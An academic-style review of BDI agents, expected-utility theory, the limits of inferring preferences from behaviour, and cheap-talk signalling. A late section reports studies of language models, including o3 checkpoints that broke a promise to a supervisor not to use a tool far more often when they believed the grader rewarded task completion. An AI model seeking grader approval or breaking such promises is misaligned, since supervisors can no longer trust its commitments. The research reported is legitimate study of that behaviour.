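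They compared these agents with Schut's BDI agent, running each one 20 times at each rate of change. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, which used the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent never did worse, and it did far better when holes changed slowly, even though each new plan took it two time steps. At the highest rates of change the agents performed about equally, partly because most holes disappeared before the agents could reach them. Simari and Parsons report the same overall pattern in their 2011 book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*. MDP agents did better in small worlds, but not in large ones that they couldn't solve exactly.

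The result for large grids is weaker evidence for intentions than it looks, because the window agent could see only three squares in each direction while the BDI agent could see the whole grid. Part of the difference may come from what they could see rather than how they decided. Simari and Parsons also call the 2004 results preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude. The number of states is a good reason to give up on exact policies for large problems, but committing to a goal is only one alternative. A utility-based agent can look a few steps ahead from its current state, without solving for every state in advance.

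### Combining the two designs

Looking ahead in this way also makes it possible to combine the two designs. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of planning algorithms in BDI agents, reports that nearly all interpreters for BDI languages assume the agent can observe the full state of the world. POMDPs drop this assumption, but they put everything the agent wants into one reward function. In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, Rens and Moodley (2018) want an agent such as a planetary rover to handle uncertainty like a POMDP agent and switch between tasks like a BDI agent.

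Their agent keeps a belief state, a desire level for each goal, and a set of current intentions. While a goal is not among the intentions, its desire level rises after each action by

W(g) × (1 − σ(g)),

where W(g) is the goal's importance and σ(g) is how well the agent's situation satisfies it, from 0 to 1. The goal with the highest level becomes an intention if it is compatible with the present ones. The agent then looks a few steps ahead and picks the actions that best satisfy its intentions, weighted by importance, after subtracting costs. If it has made too little progress on an intention over its last few steps, it can drop it and pursue something else. For example, an agent whose wallet gets stolen at the cinema will eventually stop trying to buy a snack. Its desire for one will keep growing, though, and will probably become an intention again when the agent gets home.

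In one simulation, the agent had 100 actions to visit the corners of a 6 × 6 grid and collect 12 scattered items. Its movements and sensor failed 5% of the time. When collecting had all the weight, the agent collected 11 items on average. When collecting and one corner had equal weight, it collected 3.5 items and visited that corner 4.6 times. Designers can therefore steer the agent by changing the weights. In a second simulation, the agent had to keep a battery pack within a voltage range while charging the batteries. With equal weights, it kept the pack in range 65.8% of the time when it could pursue both goals at once, and 53.6% when it had to alternate. Rens and Moodley didn't run a plain POMDP agent or a plain BDI agent on the same tasks, so the results don't establish that combining the two works better than using either alone.

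Other combinations change less. Rens and Moodley describe AgentSpeak+, in which a programmer writes a BDI plan as usual but can leave some steps for a POMDP planner to fill in when the agent reaches them. They also describe a 2008 method by Pereira and colleagues that solves a POMDP in advance and converts the optimal policy into a library of BDI plans. An agent using this library doesn't have to plan while acting, but it must store a plan for every contingency, and the designer must solve the POMDP again whenever the model of the world changes.

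In Pereira and colleagues' method, the BDI plans are just another way of storing an optimal policy, so the specification stays the same. Rens and Moodley's design changes the specification, because its desire levels and its rules for adding and dropping intentions alter what the agent maximises from one moment to the next. Those levels and rules don't come from a calculation of what would be best over the long run.

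### Same behaviour, different design

In *How to decide what to do?*, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2004) compare classical decision theory and BDI models with qualitative decision theory and knowledge-based systems. All four approaches represent information, motivation and a set of alternatives. Decision theory adds a rule that picks the best decision. A BDI model instead specifies relations between beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. These relations make up an agent type, such as the selfish or social agent of the BOID architecture, and constrain how the agent deliberates. An agent type and a decision rule are different kinds of specification, even though they can lead to the same action, as in Simari and Parsons' first three propositions.

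When the assumptions of those propositions hold, adding intentions changes the agent's program but not its specification, as with the two ways of building a calculator. Having intentions therefore doesn't in itself conflict with maximising expected utility. But the behaviour of ordinary BDI agents does differ from the optimal policy, because they choose goals before they know what achieving them will require, and they ignore options that might have been better. Bratman and his colleagues wanted to add the rules that produce these differences.

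A full policy also contains more than the plan that policyToIplan extracts from it. Suppose the carrier's best route to dock 3 passes a scanner that logs every robot. The extracted plan is a list of moves that leads to the carrier both reaching the dock and being logged. But the policy also covers states in which the scanner is off or the dock is closed. If the carrier would still take the route with the scanner off, but not with the dock closed, it is trying to reach the dock, and the logging is a side effect. This is close to the test Bratman used for the two bombers, so a policy can capture part of the difference between what an agent intends and what it merely expects.

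Policies explain the persistence of intentions less well. An agent that only looks up a stored policy will stick to one of Bratman's two bookshops, but an agent that recalculates overnight still faces the tie. A designer could include in the model the time and computation that recalculating takes, and sticking to the choice might then be optimal. But, as with a penalty for reopening a question, an agent that is short of time can't do the extra calculation as it goes along. Such an agent has no optimal policy, so its intentions can't be just parts of one.

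These models don't include messages, so they don't show what an agent following a policy could say about its plans. If the loader asked a utility-based carrier where it was going, the carrier could run policyToIplan and answer "dock 3, by aisle 6", which would accurately report its present plan. But if a better job came up at eleven, the same policy might send the carrier elsewhere, and having made the report would give it no reason to keep to dock 3.

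## Can one model both choose actions and explain them?

A carrier that reports "dock 3, by aisle 6" describes its own plan. A loader that only sees the carrier turn into aisle 6 has to infer the beliefs and goals behind the movement. Researchers often use expected-utility maximisation both to choose actions and to explain them. Kibble takes the requirements for a full account of rationality from Bermúdez, who argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) that no single version of the theory can do both.

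### Three projects

Bermúdez distinguishes three uses of a theory of rationality. An agent can use it to work out what to do, given its beliefs and desires (the action-guiding role). A third party can use it to assess the agent, including whether the agent overlooked an option or described its problem badly. An observer can use it to explain or predict what the agent does (the explanatory role).

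The mathematics of expected utility does not settle what a utility is, when two outcomes count as the same, or how past decisions bear on present ones. Bermúdez reviews the main answers to each question and argues that no combination of them suits more than one of the three projects.

If a utility only summarises an agent's choices, the agent can use it to keep those choices consistent, but an observer can't cite it as their cause. If it instead measures how good an outcome really is, an assessor can use it to criticise a choice nobody has faced before. The agent can't use this measure, though, because the agent knows what is good only through its own beliefs.

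Past decisions raise a similar problem. Someone wants to go to a bar without drinking, but knows they will want a drink once they are there. A "resolute" chooser goes and sticks to their decision not to drink. This makes sense to an observer who regards the person as one agent over time. At the bar, though, the person has only their present preferences. If these favour keeping to earlier decisions, the person is doing what they now prefer. If they don't, it is unclear what could motivate the person not to drink. A carrier that has announced a delivery and gets a better offer at eleven is in the same position. Bermúdez, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, uses resolute choice to show that making the theory more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another.

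### The last large apple

A simple example illustrates the problem of deciding when outcomes count as the same. A guest takes a large apple when the bowl has several large ones. Later, when only one large apple is left, the guest takes a small one because taking the last large one would seem greedy.

If the outcomes are "a large apple" and "a small apple", no utility function fits both choices, since each apple would have to be worth more than the other. If "the last large apple" is a separate outcome, a utility function can fit both, for example by assigning 3 to a large apple, 2 to a small one and 1 to the last large one. The finer description also captures the guest's reason.

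But an observer can make any choice look consistent by redescribing the outcomes like this. Even if the guest took a small apple for no reason on a Tuesday, the observer could count "a large apple on a Tuesday" as a separate outcome. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and staying at home to Rome, which bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. But if every outcome includes the rejected alternative, no outcome appears in more than one choice, so no two choices can ever conflict. Maurice can also never choose between the two kinds of staying at home, so an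 observer has to guess which he prefers, and different guesses give him different utilities.

Philosophers have therefore proposed rules for when two outcomes count as different:

| Rule | When "the last large apple" is a separate outcome |
|---|---|
| Broome: it must be rational to prefer one to the other | If it is reasonable to mind taking the last one |
| James Dreier: the agent must actually prefer one to the other | If the guest does prefer one to the other |
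| Philip Pettit: they must differ in some property the agent desires or dislikes | If the guest dislikes seeming greedy |

An observer can apply Dreier's or Pettit's rule only if they already know what the guest cares about, which is what they hoped to learn from the choice. An assessor can apply Broome's rule only if they already know which preferences are rational. The guest has less trouble, because anyone deciding what to eat already sees the apple in a particular way.

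Assessment and explanation conflict most directly when only the wording of a choice changes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to imagine a disease that threatened 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the certain option was worded as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Anyone predicting these answers has to treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, even though an assessor will want to count them as the same one.

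Bermúdez further concludes that decision theory can't serve any of the projects, because each depends on the others. Buchak (2009), in a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, mostly accepts that no version serves all three, but thinks this further argument undermines that claim. Bermúdez allows, for instance, that a version in which utilities depend on how the agent sees an outcome can guide action but can't assess it. If guiding and assessing action were inseparable, that version couldn't guide action either. Buchak's objection still allows that different jobs may need different versions of the theory, which an agent designer can accept.

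### What a representation theorem proves

Decision theorists usually infer utilities from preferences, using a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and it assumes that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
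- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it still does after somebody mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The theorem states that for any such agent there is a function *u* on outcomes such that

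L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. The only other functions that work are those of the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

If a loader most wants the pallet on time and least wants no pallet at all, we can set the utilities of those outcomes at 1 and 0. If the loader is indifferent between a late pallet for certain and a 70% chance of a punctual one, with no pallet otherwise, a late pallet has a utility of 0.7. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents who aren't told the probabilities. If their preferences among ordinary acts are coherent enough, those preferences determine both their utilities and their degrees of belief.

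These theorems prove that a description exists, not that anything in the agent corresponds to it. Three loaders could always make the same coherent choices by different methods. One multiplies probabilities by utilities and adds up the results, another looks up each choice in a table, and the third follows rules of thumb that a programmer adjusted until they gave the right answers. The same function *u* describes all three, but only the first uses it to choose. Buchak's chapter cites a more surprising example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, in which an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it doesn't choose by expected utility, yet its preferences are exactly those of an expected-utility maximiser.

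Some philosophers see utility as only a convenient way to represent preferences, while others think it corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. The theorems are compatible with both views. Showing that a utility function causes an agent's choices would require looking inside the agent, or changing what it wants and seeing whether its choices change to match.

### How much does the theory explain?

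Kibble quotes Davidson to support the idea that explaining actions requires beliefs and desires as well as decision theory. In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), Davidson writes that the theory's axioms "lend little empirical force to explanations of action", at least compared with claims about what the agent wants and believes.

The essay replies to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an action by the agent's reasons relies on a general law about what rational agents do. Davidson argues that if we are told President Ford compromised on an energy bill to please the voters, we learn a lot about what Ford might do in other circumstances and almost nothing about other people. The explanation therefore gets most of its content from the desire and belief it attributes to Ford, and very little from a law about rational agents.

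Davidson had also spent about three years testing decision theory in experiments, and came to doubt what they showed. If someone's choices broke the axioms, the experimenters could always suppose that the person saw option B differently when it appeared beside A than when it appeared beside C. Davidson describes a pair of choices from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments:

| Options | What almost everyone chose |
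|---|---|
| A 50% chance of $1,000, or $400 for certain | $400 for certain |
| A 10% chance of $1,000, or a 20% chance of $400 | The 10% chance of $1,000 |

If getting nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that $400 is worth more than half as much as $1,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than half. But Tversky pointed out that getting nothing may feel worse to someone who has turned down a certain $400. If $1,000 is worth 10, $400 is worth 4.5 and this more painful nothing is worth −2, the first gamble is worth 4, which is less than 4.5. In the second pair, where getting nothing is still worth 0, the options are worth 1 and 0.9. Both choices now maximise expected utility because we have redescribed an outcome, as we did for the guest at the party.

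Davidson still sees a use for the theory, which he compares to the theory of length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, it would be unclear what a number for a length meant, so we interpret our measurements in a way that keeps the relation transitive. The theory's axioms similarly make it possible to attribute degrees of belief and desire.

Buchak gives the theory a somewhat larger role. On her account, an interpreter finds the coherent set of preferences closest to the agent's actual ones and derives the agent's beliefs and desires from that set. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. The interpreter can attribute this to carelessness instead of inventing a desire to get wet. The theory explains the general pattern and identifies the exceptions.

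The axioms can also be tested once something else fixes how outcomes are described. Psychologists and economists who treat outcomes simply as sums of money have found that people reliably break the axioms, and have developed alternatives such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Davidson's remark is therefore most convincing when the observer can describe outcomes freely, and applies least to a machine whose designer has listed the states it can distinguish.

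### When a designer writes the utility function

Kibble suggests that guiding and explaining actions "may sometimes collapse" into one for artificial agents, if designers can simulate actions in an exact model of the environment and the agent has something like beliefs and desires. The automated taxi, for example, took the motorway because the motorway was worth 8 and the back roads 7. The program compared these numbers to make the choice, so they also explain it. The designer's list of states also limits the possible explanations, so if the taxi has no record of the day of the week, the day can't have been part of its reason.

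This works only if the program actually calculates the function. If it uses an approximation, the explanation has to include the approximation's errors. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function for training, but the trained system acts on what it learned, which may be something else that happened to earn reward.

An agent can also use one rule to choose its own actions and another to interpret a different agent's. In Gmytrasiewicz's model, the loader chooses the action with the highest value for itself, but predicts the carrier's messages with a softmax. At λ = 1, the softmax assigns a one-in-ten chance to a message worth 2.2 less to the carrier than the alternative, though a carrier that always took the maximum would never send it. A carrier that used this softmax to choose its own messages would lose an average of 0.22 per message.

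The softmax makes sense as the loader's model of the carrier. If the loader assumed that the carrier maximised perfectly, it would give the worse message a probability of zero, and it could not apply Bayes' rule if that message arrived. The most complete utility-based account of speech therefore already uses one model to choose an agent's own actions and another to explain someone else's. This is still an extension of utility maximisation, because the loader uses the softmax only in its beliefs about the carrier and still chooses the best action itself.

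However, the softmax is only one theory of how agents make mistakes. It treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a carrier is late because it always overestimates its speed, a loader that allows only for random error may conclude that the carrier likes to keep others waiting.

### One set of messages, five explanations

How much could the loader learn if it watched the carrier for ever? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal what it wants. They divide the explanation of a policy π into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, false beliefs and short-sightedness. A pair fits the agent if

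*p*(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the policy whatever the reward is, which proves the theorem in one line.

Suppose the carrier reports on aisle 4. Its morning reports are always correct, but in the afternoon it reports "clear" even when the aisle is blocked. At least five explanations fit:

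| What the carrier wants | How it chooses its reports |
|---|---|
| Correct reports | Well in the morning, but in the afternoon low sun blinds its camera and it assumes the aisle is clear |
| Exactly the reports it sends, including the false ones | Perfectly |
| Any reports except the ones it sends | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| Incorrect reports | Backwards: whatever it wants, it does what the first carrier would do if it wanted the opposite |

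All five explanations predict every report the carrier will ever send, so we can't choose between them by observing it further. But the choice matters to anyone who wants to help the carrier. If the first explanation is right, the loader should shade the camera, and if the second is right, it should leave the carrier alone. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would give the helper a loss at least half the worst possible loss.

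Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The second, third and fourth explanations need little more than the policy itself. The fifth reverses both parts of the first, which adds almost nothing to its length. The first has to specify which reports are mistakes and why. That takes only a sentence for this carrier, but for a human it would take a detailed catalogue of biases and their sizes. The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal evidence, such as disagreements between cultures about what is irrational.

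People still often agree about what others want and when others make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn all of these assumptions from behaviour alone. The assumption that the carrier is a softmax maximiser is one of them, because a designer gives it to the loader in advance.

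The carrier's meaning is also unknown. "Clear", in the afternoon, might mean "passable with care", in which case the carrier is neither mistaken nor dishonest. Davidson proposed in 1974 that an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, much as decision theorists work out utilities and probabilities together. A loader with a fixed dictionary avoids this problem only because its designer has already settled the meanings.

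### Mental terms as description and as data

An engineer who has the carrier's program can examine it as well as the carrier's behaviour. What the engineer finds in it depends on how the designer used words like "belief".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for treating a system as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. Drivers do this when they expect the car ahead to change lanes, without knowing anything about the other driver's neurons. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed describing machines in this way, which can be the only practical method for systems too complicated to describe physically. A designer might also plan a carrier in terms of what it believes and intends, then build it as a simple machine that switches between a few fixed states and has no separate beliefs or intentions. Saying that this carrier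 "believes aisle 4 is blocked" then summarises how it tends to behave.

For an AgentSpeak carrier, the same sentence means that a certain entry is in its belief base. An engineer can find the entry, delete it, and check whether the carrier then drives into aisle 4. This evidence would rule out several of the absurd explanations in the table, which is an advantage of the BDI architecture for explaining what an agent did.

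But a piece of data labelled an "intention" explains nothing if no part of the program reads it. It also matters how the data leads to the action. Davidson imagines a man who wants to break a pot and stamps on the floor, believing that this will do it. The stamping doesn't affect the pot, but it makes a bystander swear. The swearing offends the man, who swings round and knocks the pot over. His desire caused the pot to break, but he broke it by accident. Similarly, a carrier's stored intention explains its arrival at dock 3 only if the carrier got there by carrying out the plan rather than, say, through a fault in the planner.

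### Do language models have utility functions?

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model or labels its beliefs, so researchers have to test whether such descriptions fit. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random noise. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent preferences as they get larger.

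Later work has looked more closely at the inconsistencies that remain. If noise around a single ranking caused them, the frequencies of a model's choices would follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Where *p*ᵢⱼ is how often the model chooses *i* over *j*,

*p*ᵢₖ ≥ max(*p*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼₖ) whenever *p*ᵢⱼ and *p*ⱼₖ are both at least ½.

If a model's choices come from a single ranking with independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this pattern in every model and dataset it tested. This contradicts the earlier result less than it might seem to, because one ranking can predict the more frequent choice in most pairs and still get the frequencies wrong.

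There are also simpler checks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists conditions that a model's word probabilities must meet before anyone can treat them as stable preferences. One is that two labels for the same option should each get half the probability. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' judgments of what other people want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. An agent that relies on such estimates to act for a user may therefore choose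 differently depending on how it asks for them.

Even a good fit leaves open whether the utilities influence anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. The utilities they fitted predicted 94.4% of choices that they had kept out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was one the model had ranked either high or low, and other language models judged the entries without knowing which. Their results were:

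| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome v. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Extra instruction to make an effort v. none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task v. "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since they did when told to try harder. Their work got worse when success would lead to harmful outcomes, so they did not ignore the outcomes. But the ranking that predicted their choices so well did not predict their effort. The experiment covered only short pieces of writing and none of the strongest closed models. For the models tested, it shows that a utility function can accurately describe one kind of choice without being a general motive.

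### Changing a belief to find a desire

If a model's behaviour depends on what it wants and what it believes, researchers can change a belief and see which way the behaviour moves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to test whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. As in the carrier's problem, two explanations can fit one policy, because a model that wants a high score and one that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

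They start by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

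Δ = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for),

where R is how often a copy uses the style, and the logit of a rate *r* is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Both beliefs have to change at once. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed only one, and the models applied the changed belief to other parties. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it adopted the style. It appeared to be obeying the EU but was still trying to please the leadership.

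They tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results slightly favoured the grader over users even for the model trained to please users, perhaps because that model's training had worked least well.

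They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its work only by using it. The documents set honesty against completing the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
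|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding-style tests, siding with the grader also increased over the run, while results for conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

This is better evidence for a belief-desire explanation than a utility fit is, because it shows that changing the belief changes the action. It also doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own reasons, which may leave out beliefs it acts on. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still partly applies. A model that wanted to annoy its grader and always chose badly would produce the same table, and researchers dismiss this possibility because they assume the model is roughly competent. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding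 changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues add that the evidence for an increase comes from a single training run, that the tasks were mostly short, and that the extra training might have changed more than the intended beliefs.

The explanation is still useful to a supervisor dealing with the late version. The model had to make the same promise under both beliefs, so the promise alone was a poor guide to whether it would use the tool. Knowing what the model believed about the grader would have made its behaviour much easier to predict.

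## Can questions, requests and promises be reduced to changes in belief?

The promise that o3 had to make gave a supervisor little reason to change their mind. In Gmytrasiewicz's model, changing minds is the only thing a message can do. Ho and colleagues write this into the speaker's reward, which in their model is

R = θ₁ × Δ₁ + θ₂ × Δ₂.

Δ₁ is the change in how strongly the hearer believes something the speaker wants to get across, such as that the curtains look bad to Lisa. Δ₂ is the change in how strongly the hearer believes something he would like to be true, such as that he has good taste. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ represent what the speaker cares about, so θ₂ is negative if Lisa wants to insult Paul.

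Reduction to changes in belief works for insults, and it would work for thanks and most other expressives, since they mainly show how the speaker feels. If it worked for every speech act, a utility-based agent could handle them all with a good enough model of other agents' beliefs. Assertion is the most promising case, but even there the hearer needs a reason to believe the speaker.

### Why believe a self-interested speaker?

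McEleney (2006), in *Cooperation and sincerity*, describes the two extremes. If speaker and hearer share a utility function, the speaker has no motive to mislead, except with a white lie, such as saying that it is cold to get someone to close the window. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the speaker never benefits from speaking, because an utterance can only reveal something useful to the opponent.

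Most conversations fall somewhere between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in such conversations using cheap talk, meaning messages that the hearer can't check and that don't in themselves lower the speaker's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, go through the standard example, which also applies to the warehouse.

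Suppose the carrier's load will take up some share θ of dock 3, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The carrier knows θ and the loader doesn't. The loader wants to clear exactly that share, while the carrier would like slightly more room, by an amount *b* = 1/20. If the loader clears a share *a*, the payoffs are

loader: −(*a* − θ)²

carrier: −(*a* − θ − *b*)².

If the loader believed exact figures, a carrier that needed 0.40 would say 0.45. A loader that expected this would subtract 0.05, so the carrier would add 0.10, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't last, but vague ones can. The carrier says only which of several ranges θ falls in, and the loader clears the midpoint of that range. For this to be stable, a carrier whose load lies exactly on a cut-off between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, carriers just to one side of the cut-off would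 gain by sending the wrong one. Where θₙ is the *n*th cut-off, this condition works out as

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*.

Each range is therefore 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three ranges that add up to 1 must have widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53:

| Message | Share the load needs | Share the loader clears |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Large" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

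A carrier at the upper cut-off needs 0.47 and would like 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. With four ranges, the narrowest would need a width of −0.05, so this carrier can have at most three informative messages. If *b* were 1/4 or more, no message would be informative.

The three vague words cut the loader's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016, while exact figures would cut it to 0. The carrier's temptation to exaggerate also leaves the carrier itself worse off. Its average loss is 0.018 with the three words, but would be only 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the exact truth.

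The theory guarantees none of this, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to the facts and the hearer ignores them. Agents may also struggle to find a good equilibrium. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that even approximating the best one is NP-hard in general.

### When a speaker can say more

Small changes to the example let the speaker convey more. Wolitzky considers a version with only four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A carrier that needs none of the dock and would like 0.05 can exaggerate only by claiming at least a quarter of it, which is much more than it wants. It does better by telling the truth, and so do carriers in the other three states. If the states are equally likely, a carrier can gain by exaggerating only when *b* exceeds 1/8.

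Speakers can also be informative when they want the same thing whatever the facts are. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller knows how much each is worth to the buyer and only wants to make a sale. Praising both goods would tell the buyer nothing, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

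An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is, but if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Because of this doubt, silence has milder consequences for the sender, and the two can communicate where reliable messages would have failed.

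Some speakers also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* extends the cheap-talk model by making false reports costly to the sender. Blume and colleagues report that if θ also has no upper limit, there are equilibria in which the hearer learns the exact truth. The speaker can still exaggerate in these equilibria, as when a carrier always overstates its load and the loader always corrects for it. The lying cost counts as an extension because it adds a term to the utility function. It could also supply the norm of assertion that Zheng and colleagues had to add to their model from outside, although it would still be necessary to explain why the agent has the cost.

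### Credible messages

In the cheap-talk model, a word gets its meaning from the speaker's strategy, and Dean remarks that the messages could just as well be names of football teams. People who share a language, however, already know what its words mean. *Rationalizable Signaling* notes that much of the research on credibility assumes this shared knowledge of what the signals mean and examines when the hearer should believe them.

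A 2008 blog post, *iterated beer response*, gives an example from a talk by the linguist Michael Franke. "I owe you money" is credible, because a speaker who didn't owe the money wouldn't want the hearer to think so. "You owe me money" isn't, because the speaker would be happy for the hearer to believe it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a test of this kind central to a 2006 essay on cheap talk. Roughly, a message is credible if only speakers for whom it is true would want the hearer to believe it.

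By this test, the carrier can credibly say that its load needs almost no room, since no carrier with a bigger load would want the loader to think that. It can't credibly say that it needs exactly 0.45 of the dock, because a carrier that needs 0.40 would also want the loader to believe it needs 0.45.

Credibility also depends on what could happen after the message is sent. Gmytrasiewicz points out that Joe the prankster is easier to trust if he knows you could get back at him. If you will never have the chance, you may want to check the temperature yourself. In all these cases, the hearer only has to work out which speakers would send the message, so handling assertions requires no redesign.

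### Questions as purchases of information

A question lets an agent acquire information, and decision theory already has a way to price that. The value of an answer is the expected utility of choosing after hearing it, minus the expected utility of choosing now:

V = Σ P(*o*) × max EU(*a* | *o*) − max EU(*a*),

where *o* ranges over the possible answers and each maximum is over the agent's actions *a*.

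Take a lone agent in front of the tiger's two doors. It gains 20 for opening the door to the gold, loses 50 for opening the door to the tiger, and gets 0 for walking away. With no information, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15, so the agent leaves. If someone can tell it for certain where the gold is, it will always gain 20, so it should pay up to 20 for the answer. An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. In general, an answer that is right with probability *r* is worth 70*r* − 50, which reaches zero at *r* = 5/7, or about 71%. A less reliable answer than that is worthless, because the agent would walk away whatever it heard. (An answer that was usually wrong would be useful again, since the agent could do the opposite.)

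Several answers can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. One growl is right 60% of the time, which is too unreliable to be worth anything to this agent. Two growls from the same side raise the probability that they are right to 0.69, which is still too low. Three growls agree 28% of the time, and when they do, the probability rises to 0.77 and opening a door is worth 4. The right to listen three times is therefore worth 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, but an agent that considered only the value of its next question would never start asking.

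A person chooses what to answer, unlike a tiger, whose growl depends only on where it is. Suppose the person knows where the gold is, but there is a 20% chance that they are a prankster who will name the wrong door. The answer is then worth 6 instead of 20, and it is worth nothing if the chance of a prank is above 29%. The value of asking therefore depends on how credible the answer is. Asking can also be risky, because it shows that the agent doesn't know where the gold is.

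This analysis also covers exam questions, where the teacher already knows the answer. The teacher learns what the student believes, and an agent with nested models can be uncertain about that as well as about the subject.

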